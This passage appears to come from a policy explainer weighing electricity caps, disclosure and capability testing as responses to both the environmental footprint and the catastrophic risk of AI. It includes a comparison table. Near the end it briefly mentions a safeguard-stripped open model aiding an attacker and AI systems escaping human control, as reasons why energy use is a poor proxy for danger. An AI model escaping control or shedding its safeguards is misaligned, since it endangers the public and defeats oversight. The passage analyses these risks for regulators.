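Suppose a government caps the electricity used in any training run. Suppose also, using invented rates, that each year chips do 1.4 times as many calculations per unit of electricity and better methods halve the calculations needed for a given result. After three years, the same electricity produces results that would have taken about 22 times as much at the start (1.4³ × 2³). The government has held the footprint of each training run steady, but the models have become far more capable. To limit capability as well, it would have to lower the cap every year or test the models directly.

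The table compares the likely effects of several remedies.

| Remedy | Environmental footprint | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing computing and electricity use | Gives assessors better data | Helps regulators find the largest models |
| Limiting the size of training runs | Cuts resource use directly | Slows the largest developers, but less each year |
| Making chips and models more efficient | Cuts the impact of each request, though total use may grow | Makes powerful systems cheaper to build and run |
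| Moving to low-carbon electricity | Cuts carbon emissions | No direct effect |
| Deciding against an unnecessary chatbot | Saves its resources | Very little effect |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Uses some extra electricity | Reveals dangers before release |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for safety and environmental officials to share, since they want many of the same figures. A limit on scale is also useful to both, provided that they don't assume a model is safer because it uses less electricity.

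A small open model with its safeguards removed could help an attacker while running on a laptop, and measuring its energy use would not reveal the risk. By contrast, a service that makes millions of short videos can use a lot of electricity without being able to design a weapon or escape human control. A regulator that ranked AI services by electricity use would inspect the video service first.

Pajot worried that proposals to build nuclear reactors at data centres would spread nuclear technology into a lightly regulated industry. Even if such a reactor were perfectly safe, a model trained on its electricity would be just as dangerous as the same model trained on coal power.
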